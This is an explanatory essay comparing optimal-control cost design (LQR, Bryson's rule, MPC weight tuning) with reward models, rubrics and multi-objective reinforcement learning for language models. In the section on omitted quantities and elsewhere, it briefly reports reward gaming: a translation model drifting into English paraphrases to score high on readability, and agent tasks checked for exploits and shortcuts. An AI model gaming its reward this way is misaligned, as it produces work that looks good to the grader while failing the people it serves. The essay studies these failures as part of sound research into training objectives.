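# How Control Engineers Specify and Tune Objectives, and What Carries Over to Reward Models

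## Cost functions in control and reward models in language-model training

Control engineering is the design of devices that keep a machine or process behaving as its operators need, such as an autopilot that holds an altitude or a regulator that holds the temperature of a chemical reactor. In optimal control, the engineer writes a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to any course of behaviour, and a computer works out the controller that makes that number as small as possible. Developers of large language models similarly assign a numerical reward to each answer the model produces, often using a second neural network called the reward model, and adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the two methods share much of their mathematics. Control engineers have spent more than sixty years learning how carefully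 written objectives go wrong. Reward models are much newer, and their developers may be able to use what control engineers have learned.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state is the set of variables that describe it at a given moment, and its input is whatever the controller can set. Feedback means that the controller keeps computing the input from the measured state instead of following a schedule fixed in advance. If a gust of wind pushes an aircraft off course, the next measurement shows the error and the controller adjusts the input to correct it.

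The standard problem of the field is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. The plant obeys a linear equation,

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is the state, written as a column of numbers, and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes when nobody touches the controls, and B describes what the input does to it. The cost is

J = integral from 0 to infinity of (x'Qx + u'Ru) dt

The prime marks a transpose, so x'Qx is a sum of squares and products of the state variables, weighted by the entries of Q. It grows as the state moves away from its target, which is zero. The term u'Ru does the same for the input. Friedland's textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* explains that without this term, the calculation tends to produce signals that no motor or valve can deliver. The two terms conflict because driving the state to zero faster takes larger inputs.

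The best controller turns out to be a fixed matrix K, the gain, that multiplies the measured state:

u = -Kx, with K = R^-1 B'P

The matrix P comes from the algebraic Riccati equation,

A'P + PA - P B R^-1 B'P + Q = 0

P determines the lowest cost that any controller can achieve from a starting state x(0), which is x(0)'P x(0). The Riccati equation requires the remaining cost to fall at exactly the rate at which the plant incurs cost. Its first two terms give the change in future cost if the plant drifts without input, Q adds the penalty for being away from the target, and the term with the minus sign is the reduction in cost from good control, net of the control effort. In the formula for K, the factor B'P measures how much a change in the input would change the future cost, and R^-1 divides this by the weight on control effort.

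Hespanha's lecture *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)* proves the result by completing the square. For any input that brings the state to zero, the cost equals x(0)'P x(0) plus the integral of (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx). The first term does not depend on the input, and the second is never negative and is zero when u = -Kx, so no other such input has a lower cost. The Riccati equation usually has several solutions, and engineers use the one that makes the closed loop (the plant with its controller attached) stable. Such a solution exists if the input can act on every unstable part of the plant and every unstable part affects the cost. Hespanha points out that without the second condition, the cost could be very small while the state grows without bound.

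Given A, B, Q and R, software computes K automatically. Friedland regards that step as numerical analysis and the choice of Q and R as the real design work.

### A cart on a line

A small example makes the formulas concrete. A cart moves along a straight track, and the controller sets its acceleration. The state consists of the position p, measured from the target, and the speed v, so that dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. The cost is the integral of

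q1 p² + q2 v² + r u²

with three weights for the engineer to choose. Let P have the entries a and c on its diagonal and b in the other two places. The Riccati equation then breaks up into three ordinary equations:

q1 - b²/r = 0

a - bc/r = 0

q2 + 2b - c²/r = 0

The first gives b = sqrt(q1 r), and the third then gives c = sqrt(r(q2 + 2b)). (The negative roots also solve the algebra, but they belong to controllers that push the cart away from the target or feed its speed.) Since the input acts only on the speed, the gains are k1 = b/r and k2 = c/r, that is,

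k1 = sqrt(q1/r)

k2 = sqrt(q2/r + 2 sqrt(q1/r))

and the controller is u = -k1 p - k2 v. It behaves like a spring of stiffness k1 with a damper of strength k2.

With q1 = 1, q2 = 0 and r = 1, the gains are 1 and about 1.41. A cart released one metre from the target first accelerates towards it at 1 metre per second squared and overshoots by about 4 per cent. Raising q1 to 16 gives gains of 4 and about 2.83, so the cart reaches the target in half the time, but the first push is four times as hard. Returning q1 to 1 and setting q2 to 2 makes the second gain exactly 2 and eliminates the overshoot. Doubling all three weights doesn't change the gains, which depend only on the ratios between the weights.

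Model predictive control, or MPC, replaces the single formula with repeated planning. At every time step a computer measures the state, uses the plant's equations to predict the effects of different input sequences over a short future, and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. It applies only the first input, then plans again from a new measurement at the next step, which provides the feedback. This takes more computation, but it lets the engineer write limits directly into the problem, so that the controller plans only with inputs that satisfy them. If the cart's motor cannot exceed 2 metres per second squared, the LQR controller with q1 = 16 still commands 4 at a distance of one metre. Friedland warns that a loop which looks stable in the linear analysis may become unstable when the input reaches its limit.

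### Learning a reward from comparisons

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers to a prompt. Nobody has a formula over tokens that defines a good answer to an arbitrary question, so there is no obvious choice of Q. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses people's comparisons of answers.

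*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic procedure, which has three stages. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, they have the language model answer new prompts and adjust it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, whose method OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, the second stage used 33,000 prompts and the third 31,000.

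The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score s. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^-(s1 - s2))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88 per cent. For each recorded comparison, the training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's actual choice. If the network already puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead, the loss is about 0.13 and the correction is small. If it puts that answer 2 points behind, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction to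 the score difference is roughly seven times as strong. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

This procedure still uses weights, but nobody writes them down. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the comparisons often combine several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which annotators apply by interpreting the developer's written guidelines. An annotator who prefers a blunt correct answer to a kind vague one has in effect set a ratio like q1/q2. The network has to infer that ratio from many such choices.

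In the last stage the developers look for the policy that maximises

average score - beta × KL(policy, reference)

The KL term is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The weight beta sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the reference. No Riccati equation exists for this kind of problem, so training searches for a better policy by trial. One common method, which *GLM-5* (2026) describes for agent training, is to draw several attempts at the same problem, score each, and subtract the group's average from each score. Attempts above the average become more probable and those below it less. If four attempts score 3, 1, 1 and -1, the average is 1, so the first becomes more probable, the last becomes less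 probable, and the other two have no effect.

### Checks, rubrics and graders

By 2026, a network trained on comparisons was one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback from verifiable rewards and from rubrics. A program produces a verifiable reward by comparing the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between preference models, which apply almost anywhere but can be opaque and need human comparisons, and programmatic checks, which are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check.

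Rubrics are meant to provide some of the clarity of a programmatic check on tasks that no program can grade. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt or in a particular field, and a language model grades the answer on each. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of these grades, with one weight per criterion. Suppose the rubric for a question about a medicine gives a weight of 5 to the correct dose, 3 to a warning about interactions and 1 to brevity. A short answer with the right dose and no warning earns 6 out of 9. This is the closest thing in language-model training to the cart's cost, because the terms and weights are written down for others to read. But the grade for "warns about interactions" is the output of another neural network, whereas the cart's position is measured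 by a sensor.

Developers now combine these sources in different ways. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it has replaced the conventional scalar reward model with rubrics and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. The model being trained also serves as the grader, and DeepSeek trains both abilities together. A control engineer would find this odd, since the measuring instrument changes along with the thing it measures. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with robust scoring from a small set of human annotations. The GLM-5 team kept more of the older methods, combining rules and generative reward models with outcome reward models, which predict whether an answer is correct. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a combination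 of programmatic checks, rubrics and generative reward models calibrated to human judgments, used to train the open-weight model Beam. Beam's reinforcement learning involved more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, far too many for people to grade by hand.

Even a perfect verifier does not fully determine the objective. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length, and must then decide how much weight to give each. DeepSeek, for example, applies a different length penalty for each of its model's reasoning modes. These penalties are hand-set weights, like those control engineers use in cost functions.

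### Where the uncertainty sits

The vocabulary of control carries over to language models without much strain.

| | Cart under LQR | Single-turn text generation | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | The prompt and the tokens so far | The exchange so far, plus files, programs and websites that the model sees only in part |
| Input | Acceleration | The next token | Text and calls to tools |
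| Plant | Laws of motion, with rough values for friction and the motor's response | Appending the token | Appending the text, then whatever the tools return |
| Objective | A formula the engineer wrote | A learned score, often with checks and rubrics | Tests of the result, often with graders |

The two fields differ in what people are unsure about. The LQR formulas treat A and B as known, but on a real cart the wheels stick, the load changes and the motor responds late, so the engineer always has to worry that the plant will not do what the equations predict. The cost formula does not raise this doubt, because anyone can correctly evaluate q1 p² + q2 v² + r u² at any state, including one the cart has never visited. However, Friedland admits that the resulting value seldom reflects exactly what the engineer wants.

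In single-turn text generation, by contrast, the result of appending a token is known exactly in advance. Lambert's comparison of RLHF with standard reinforcement learning goes further and treats the whole answer as one action, with no state transitions. The reward, however, is estimated from a finite set of comparisons. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like the ones people compared.

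Results from Christian and colleagues suggest how imprecise a reward model's estimate can be. They took ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard, and gave each a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. They then used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. One-token replies are unusual inputs for networks trained on full answers, so the models may well disagree less on ordinary text. By contrast, two engineers who agree on a cost function for the cart must rank its trajectories the same way.

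The claim that the plant is known also needs qualifying, because it holds only up to the last token of the answer. What happens when a person reads the advice and acts on it is as uncertain as any physical process, and the reward model's score has to serve as a proxy for all of it. In effect, the reward includes some of the uncertainty that an engineer would assign to the plant.

Language-model training comes closer to control when the model works as an agent, running programs and searching the web over many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, contrasts the single-step decision problem of ordinary language-model training with the extended, partially observed problem that an agent faces. *Agent-R1* (2025), a software framework for training agents, treats each round of interaction as a transition with an observation,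 an action and a change in the environment. Unlike in the control engineer's model, however, nobody can write down the matrices A and B for a software repository or a search engine, so developers run the real system, or a sandboxed copy of it, many times. DeepSeek reports that one cluster manages hundreds of thousands of such sandboxes at once.

The copies can fail much as hardware does. The GLM-5 team found that coding sandboxes sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the model, which adds noise to the reward. The team records why each attempt failed and discards failures caused by environment crashes. If more than half of a group of attempts remains, it repeats valid attempts to replace the discarded ones. Otherwise, it drops the group. The reward for such tasks is often more reliable than a learned score, since GLM-5's coding environments check whether tests that used to fail now pass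 and whether tests that used to pass still do. But a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, and the team also has its terminal tasks inspected for exploits and shortcuts. An agent's developers can therefore be unsure of both the plant and the reward.

To decide what carries over from control, we need to ask whether each practice or theorem depends on knowing the cost as a formula, and what remains of it when the cost is itself an estimate. Some of the engineers' habits for choosing and revising weights seem to require little more than an editable objective and behaviour that someone can inspect. Their stability guarantees rest on equations for the plant, which a language model either satisfies trivially or, as an agent, does not have. Inverse optimal control, the search for costs that would explain an observed behaviour, is clearly related to fitting a reward model to human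 choices, though Lambert remarks that researchers often treat the two as separate areas of study.

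## Choosing weights: units, scale and what the cost leaves out

Weights put quantities with different units on a common scale. The cart's cost adds squared position, squared speed and squared acceleration, weighted by q1, q2 and r. With q1 = 100 and r = 0.25, being 0.1 metres off target for one second adds 1 to the cost, and so does accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for one second. An engineer who chooses those two weights has decided that the two are equally bad. The cart's gains depend only on the ratios between the weights, which is why doubling all three left the gains unchanged. The engineer therefore makes only two independent choices when setting the three weights.

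Even with every weight set to one, the relative importance of each term depends on the units. In metres and seconds, an error of 1 metre is as bad as an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. If someone then installs a sensor that reports position in millimetres and leaves the weights alone, the same error counts a million times as much, although nobody has decided that position matters more. The stiffness k1 (converted back to metres) rises from 1 to 1,000.

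### Bryson's rule

The usual remedy is Bryson's rule, which makes each weight one over the square of the largest acceptable value of its quantity. As Hespanha explains in *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)*, every term then equals 1 when its quantity is at the limit, whatever the units. Suppose the cart should stay within 0.1 metres of the target and below 0.5 metres per second, and its motor can manage 2 metres per second squared. The weights are

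q1 = 1/0.1² = 100

q2 = 1/0.5² = 4

r = 1/2² = 0.25

and the gains follow from the formulas for the cart:

k1 = sqrt(100/0.25) = 20

k2 = sqrt(4/0.25 + 2 × 20) = 7.48

A cart released at rest 0.1 metres from the target gets a first push of 20 × 0.1 = 2 metres per second squared, the most the motor can deliver. On this cart, k1 always equals the acceleration limit divided by the position limit. With all weights at one, the gains are 1 and 1.73. The cart then makes much the same movement but takes about 4.5 times as long, and the first push is a twentieth of the motor's maximum.

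Bryson's rule uses limits to set the weights but does not enforce them. If the cart starts 0.1 metres off and is moving away at 0.5 metres per second, both at their limits, the controller commands 5.7 metres per second squared, nearly three times the motor's limit of 2. Limits ten times as large (1 metre, 5 metres per second and 20 metres per second squared) would produce the same gains, because the gains depend only on the ratios between the limits. To keep the cart within the limits, an engineer has to write them as constraints.

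Hespanha remarks that the rule usually gives good results but is often just the starting point for trial and error. The course notes *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)* give the same starting weights and describe the whole method as a mathematical recipe that engineers repeat with different matrices until simulations meet the specification. Lindsay (1969) surveyed the literature in *Selection of Weighting Matrices for the Design of Linear Regulator Systems* and found that the most widely used method was already to make an educated guess, observe the result and update the guess. Lindsay complained that nothing guaranteed an acceptable result in a feasible number of trials.

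The adjustments can be large. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) describes a controller for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum whose weights were first set by Bryson's rule. The designers then multiplied the weights on the four states by 10, 5, 50 and 0.1, and the weight on the motor voltage by 250. Multiplying a weight by 250 has the same effect as dividing the acceptable value by about 16, so the acceptable voltage fell from 2.5 volts to 0.16. The final weights reflected the balance the designers liked between the states and control effort, and no longer represented actual limits.

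### Trade-off curves

Changing a weight moves the design along a trade-off curve. In *Linear Controller Design*, Boyd and Barratt (1991) plot overshoot against actuator effort and shade the combinations that some controller can achieve. The useful designs lie on the edge of the shaded region, where reducing either quantity means increasing the other. These designs are Pareto optimal, and minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always finds one.

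For the cart the curve has a formula. Set q2 to zero, release the cart one metre from the target, and let E be the integral of the squared position and U the integral of the squared acceleration. Every optimal design then satisfies

E³ × U = 27/64

With q1 = r = 1, E is 1.06 and U is 0.35. Raising q1 to 16 halves E to 0.53 and multiplies U by eight, to 2.83. Deciding whether halving E is worth an eightfold increase in U is much easier than deciding whether q1 should be 1 or 16. The weights also determine how the terms trade off near the optimum. Boyd and Barratt show that small changes in two terms there are in inverse proportion to their weights, so at q1 = 16, a small further reduction in squared error increases squared effort by sixteen times as much.

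Formulas like this exist only for a few special cases. But engineers can often compute the exact trade-off curve numerically, as Barratt and Boyd (1989) show in *Example of Exact Trade-Offs in Linear Controller Design*, using a plant much like the cart with some extra lag. This lets engineers find out that a specification is impossible before they spend weeks on the weights. Developers of language models have no such calculation, so they train at several settings and plot the results. The plot shows what those runs achieved, but not what a better run might achieve.

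Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose three possible answers to a question score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for completeness and brevity. If completeness has weight w and brevity 1 - w, the first answer's weighted sum is w, the second's is 1 - w and the balanced answer's is always 0.4. Either w or 1 - w is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced answer, although neither of the others beats it on both criteria. Boyd and Barratt draw a trade-off curve with a dent of this kind. They note that minimising the largest weighted term, instead of the sum, can reach every Pareto-optimal design. With equal weights, this method picks the balanced answer, because its largest shortfall from a perfect score is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the others.

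Randomising between answers removes the problem on average. Tossing a coin between the first two answers gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beat the balanced answer on both counts. Mixtures fill in every dent in the trade-off curve, so weighted sums no longer miss any point on it. A language model's policy is already a mixture, since it gives each possible answer a probability. However, each reader sees only one answer, and might well prefer the balanced one to a coin toss between an essay and a single word.

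### Quantities missing from the cost

Trade-off curves cover only the terms included in the cost. Leaving a quantity out is sometimes harmless. The cart behaved reasonably with q2 = 0 because it cannot keep moving without accumulating a position error. *Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026) similarly gives zero weight to one of the six states of a car and trailer. The designers reason that this state is not a failure mode and rely on its coupling to the other states to regulate it.

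Setting q1 to zero is a mistake, however, because the gain k1 also becomes zero and the controller only damps the speed. The cart stops wherever it is and stays there, which adds nothing to the cost.

An unstable quantity is worse. Imagine a reactor whose excess temperature x feeds on itself, so that

dx/dt = x + u

where u is heating or cooling, and suppose the cost is the integral of u² alone. The cheapest policy is to do nothing. An excess of 0.001 degrees then reaches 22 degrees after ten seconds and 485,000 after twenty, by which time the reactor is long gone and the cost is still exactly zero.

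The regulator's requirement that every unstable part of the plant affect the cost rules this out. Control engineers call it the detectability condition, and it also covers motions that neither grow nor die out. A linear plant meets the condition if Qv is nonzero for every direction v where Av = λv and λ has a real part of zero or more. The cart has one such direction, displacement with no speed, so q1 must be positive. The reactor needs only some positive weight on x, however small, because unchecked growth would then make the cost infinite. With the cost q x² + u², the best gain is 1 + sqrt(1 + q), so even q = 0.0001 gives a gain just above 2, and the excess dies away.

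This protection does not carry over to language models. Nobody has the matrix A needed to run the test, and most scores are bounded. If a score runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.01, the policy can ruin the quality that the score measures and lose at most 0.01 in reward. Developers can still ask, as engineers do, what could get worse without any score falling much.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. Under standard training, a model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English paraphrases scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation by a model trained with their corrected method scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for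 accuracy, a total of only 1.09.

### Adding up reward scores

The standard training in that experiment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of the common method that compares each answer with its group's average. When each answer has several scores, GRPO first adds them into a total. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training responds to that answer.

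Subtracting the average removes any constant in a score, so the score influences training only through its variation. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* that when developers simply add scores, each score's effective weight is its standard deviation. A preference score with a standard deviation of 3 has six times the influence of a pass/fail check with a standard deviation of 0.5, even if the developer gave both a weight of one. The millimetre sensor had the same problem. Ichihara and colleagues derive a formula for the correlation between the advantage and each score. For two unrelated scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, it gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98.

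Dividing the total by its standard deviation causes another problem, which *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with two answers and two pass/fail checks. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are -0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2 but the advantages are the same, so GRPO rewards passing both checks no more than passing one. GDPO normalises each check's score within the group before adding them, so the sum is 1.41 for passing both and 0.71 for passing one. It then rescales the sums across the whole training batch.

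MO-GRPO also normalises each score separately, and both teams report gains over GRPO. In Liu and colleagues' tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on calling software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2 per cent to 32.8 per cent, and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. In the translation experiment, a separate language model compared each trained Llama model's translations with those of the untrained model. It chose the GRPO version 35.6 per cent of the time and the MO-GRPO version 68.8 per cent.

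Developers of image generators have also adopted the idea, because they often combine a learned preference score with a checklist. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that GDPO improved both, by 3.5 and 10.5 per cent, whereas training on either alone made the other worse. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar scheme that normalises three scores over the batch and adds a veto against answers that exploit the reward.

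### Observed spread and acceptable limits

Normalising each score resembles Bryson's rule, since both divide a quantity by a characteristic size before adding it to others. But Bryson's limit is a judgement about what people can tolerate, made before the controller exists, while the standard deviation depends on the answers the current policy happened to give. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, under some simplifying assumptions, GDPO in effect divides each weight by that score's standard deviation on the prompt. A score that barely varies there therefore gets a larger weight. For the cart, this would be like raising q1 every time the controller got better at holding the cart's position.

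The effect is small for pass/fail checks. Olaleye and colleagues point out that with four answers per prompt, the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four agree. The effect can be very large for continuous scores like those of a reward model. Four answers scoring 3, 1, 1 and -1 have normalised advantages of 1.22, 0, 0 and -1.22, and so do four answers scoring 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99. The differences in the second group may be only noise in the reward model.

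*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this case and reports that removing the division improved results when scores were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same problem with a small penalty for long reasoning. When every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the penalty, and the division magnifies that difference until shortening a correct answer counts as much as solving a problem. The remedy was again to remove the division.

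Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't always work. When Liu and colleagues did so in their tool-calling experiment, the model never learned the required format, and its rate of correct formatting was zero. A developer may also want rare differences to be magnified. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training caregiver agents, notes that normalisation lets a low-variance score for safety violations influence the update. For instance, if one attempt in ten contains a violation, that attempt has an advantage of about -2.8. Whether to divide seems to depend on whether small or rare differences in a particular score are meaningful, which can't be determined from the standard deviation.

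Equal influence is also a choice of weights, and it may be a poor one. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, normalising each of five unrelated scores gives the advantage a correlation of only 0.45 with each score, including the one for correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, lists four attempts at this kind of normalisation, none of which beat the team's existing method. The team attributes the first failure, which involved five reward channels, to dilution, and concludes that secondary rewards should count only once the answer is correct. The evidence is thin, since one of the other runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

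Developers cannot easily go back to Bryson's rule, because a learned score has no obvious largest acceptable value. The cart's 0.1 metres might come from the width of a loading bay, but a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero to mark where answers become unacceptable. The zero may even shift from one prompt to the next, because people compare answers to the same prompt. Differences between scores are little help in setting weights, since they measure how predictable people's choice is, not how much is at stake. Almost everyone may reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, while a dangerous error that only specialists notice may lower the score by less than a point.

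Bryson's approach makes more sense for scores with physical or countable units. Liu and colleagues limited answers to 4,000 tokens, and a developer can explain why 4,000 is acceptable and 40,000 is not. For a learned score, the nearest substitute would be to ask people to identify barely acceptable answers to each prompt and see how the reward model scores them.

### Overlapping scores

Scores that rise and fall together make the written weights harder to interpret. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write code using a reward with seven hand-set weights. Passing all the tests has a weight of 0.60, running without errors 0.25, and compiling and having valid syntax 0.05 each. But a program can't pass the tests unless it also runs, compiles and has valid syntax. Going from a program with a syntax error to one that passes is therefore worth 0.95, while going from one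 that runs but fails the tests to one that passes is worth 0.60. Similarly, an engineer who penalised the readings of two position sensors on the same cart would in effect double q1.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for the overlap automatically, with a transformation called whitening that removes the correlations between scores before adding them. It can turn a positive weight into a negative one. With two scores weighted a and b, where a is larger, this happens to the second score whenever their correlation exceeds

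2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the correlation threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with those weights, the accuracy and format scores had a correlation of about 0.98, and training lowered the format score from 0.67 to 0.13. Bai and colleagues also whiten their scores when training Meituan's LongCat-Flash model, but they add them with equal weights. With equal weights, the threshold for two scores is 1, so no reversal can occur.

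Hu and colleagues change only the divisor of the weighted sum, which keeps one large-scale score from dominating the divisor. On their coding tests, this beat both GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes. GDPO, which normalises each score separately, was about level with GRPO on the three smaller models and 1.6 points ahead on the largest, so its advantage isn't universal.

### When a weight has little effect

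On the cart, every change in a weight ratio changes the gains by a predictable amount. The effect of weights was less regular when Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one score for correctness and another for staying under the length limit. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model does it almost regardless of the weight. A trade-off curve with a sharp corner would produce the same pattern, because a wide range of weights would select the corner.

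Raising the weight on one part of a reward can even lower a model's score on that part. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models trained to write formal process descriptions. When syntactic quality had 60 per cent of the reward weight, a Llama model scored 0.662 on it, compared with 0.926 under a reward without that emphasis. Results for a Qwen model were more mixed, and the weighting had some of its intended effect.

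A perfect optimiser could not do this if the other weights kept their proportions. Let f be the average of the score whose weight goes up, and g the weighted sum of everything else. Policy 1 is best at weight w, and policy 2 is best at the higher weight w', so

w f1 + g1 ≥ w f2 + g2

w' f2 + g2 ≥ w' f1 + g1

Adding the two lines and cancelling g1 and g2 leaves (w' - w)(f2 - f1) ≥ 0, so f2 cannot be lower than f1. Control engineers can rely on this because solving the Riccati equation gives the exact optimum. If a language model gets worse at something after its developers increase that thing's weight in the reward, either training has not found the best policy for the new weights or the score used for evaluation differs from the one in the reward.

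Liu and colleagues had more success changing the form of the reward than its weights. They gave the length score only to correct answers, so that a short wrong answer earned nothing. With GDPO, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. After that change, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers, as expected.

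## The written cost and the real aim: tuning in an outer loop

When the designers of the two-wheeled pendulum multiplied its voltage weight by 250, they were judging the controller by something other than the cost it minimised. Friedland treats this as normal in *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, conceding that minimising a quadratic integral is "rarely the true design objective". Designers often can't express the real objective mathematically, and when they can, the resulting control problem is usually almost impossible to solve. Friedland calls the quadratic cost a practical compromise and tells designers not to feel guilty about it.

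Friedland also considers it impractical to predict how a given Q and R will affect the closed loop. The designer should instead compute the gains for a dozen or more combinations, simulate the response to each, and keep the gains whose response comes closest to the design objectives. With suitable software this takes a few hours.

The design cost is the formula the engineer gives the optimiser. The performance measure is the test or judgement the engineer uses to assess the finished closed-loop system. An inner loop minimises the design cost with the weights fixed, and an outer loop changes the weights according to the performance measure.

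An optimiser needs a cost that it can evaluate and minimise, and for LQR that cost must be quadratic. The engineer's real aim, such as a ride that passengers find comfortable, usually has no such form. The weights therefore need not measure how much anyone cares about position or effort. The engineer varies them to produce different controllers, and a setting is good if its controller does well on the performance measure.

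Each step has exceptions. If an operator only wants a lower energy bill, an optimiser may be able to minimise it directly, and better solvers make this possible for more aims. The conclusion also holds only if some setting of the tuning parameters produces a good controller, and none will if the cost function lacks a necessary term.

### Specifying the performance measure

Someone has to specify the outer loop's performance measure too, but this is easier than specifying the controller's cost because the measure only has to assess runs that have already happened. In *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*, Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025) race a model car whose controller plans 40 steps ahead. The controller's cost rewards progress along the track and penalises deviation from the centre line. The team wants fast laps. The cost does not directly minimise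 lap time, but the team can measure it after each lap and adjust the cost's weights.

The objection still has some force, because people can specify a performance measure badly. In *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Fadini, Ingole and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to tune four cost weights and eight feedback gains for a robot arm. As written, their measure adds 0.8 times the accumulated MPC cost to 0.2 times the average solving time. The MPC cost contains the four weights they were tuning, so halving all four would reduce the measure even if the arm moved exactly as before.

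All four weights did fall, by factors of between 1.3 and 4.3. Fadini and colleagues offer other explanations, for instance that overly aggressive tracking can cause instability. The arm's average tracking error also fell, by 41.9 per cent in simulation (from 2.29 to 1.33 millimetres) and by 25.8 per cent on the real arm. This separate check showed that the gain was real, since the measure could have fallen without any improvement in tracking.

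### Weights that correct the model

A tuned weight can also make up for errors in the plant's equations. Take the reactor whose excess temperature feeds on itself, and let b be the strength of its heating and cooling:

dx/dt = x + bu

For the cost q x² + r u², the best gain is

K = (1 + sqrt(1 + b² q/r)) / b

Suppose that b is really 1 and that the engineer wants q/r = 1. The best gain is then 2.41. If the engineer believes that b is 2 and enters q/r = 1, the formula gives a gain of only 1.62. The real reactor then returns to its target more slowly, and its real cost is 21 per cent above the minimum. If the engineer instead raises q/r until the real cost stops falling, the search ends at q/r = 3.41, where the formula with b = 2 gives the best gain of 2.41.

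Someone who read that design cost would conclude that the engineer cares 3.41 times as much about temperature as about effort, when the extra weight only corrects for a false belief about the cooling. Anyone who infers a cost from the behaviour of an agent with false beliefs can make the same mistake. The weight and the model also have to change together. If a colleague measures b correctly and updates the model but leaves q/r at 3.41, the gain becomes 3.10 and the real cost is about 5 per cent above the minimum.

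Positive weights cannot correct every error. A designer who believes that b is 0.5 gets a gain of more than 4 from any positive q/r. Only a negative ratio, about -3.83, would bring the gain down to 2.41.

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for MPC. Let V(s) be the lowest real cost that any controller can achieve from state s. Without discounting, their modified cost for one step is

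real cost of the step + expected V at the real next state - expected V at the model's next state

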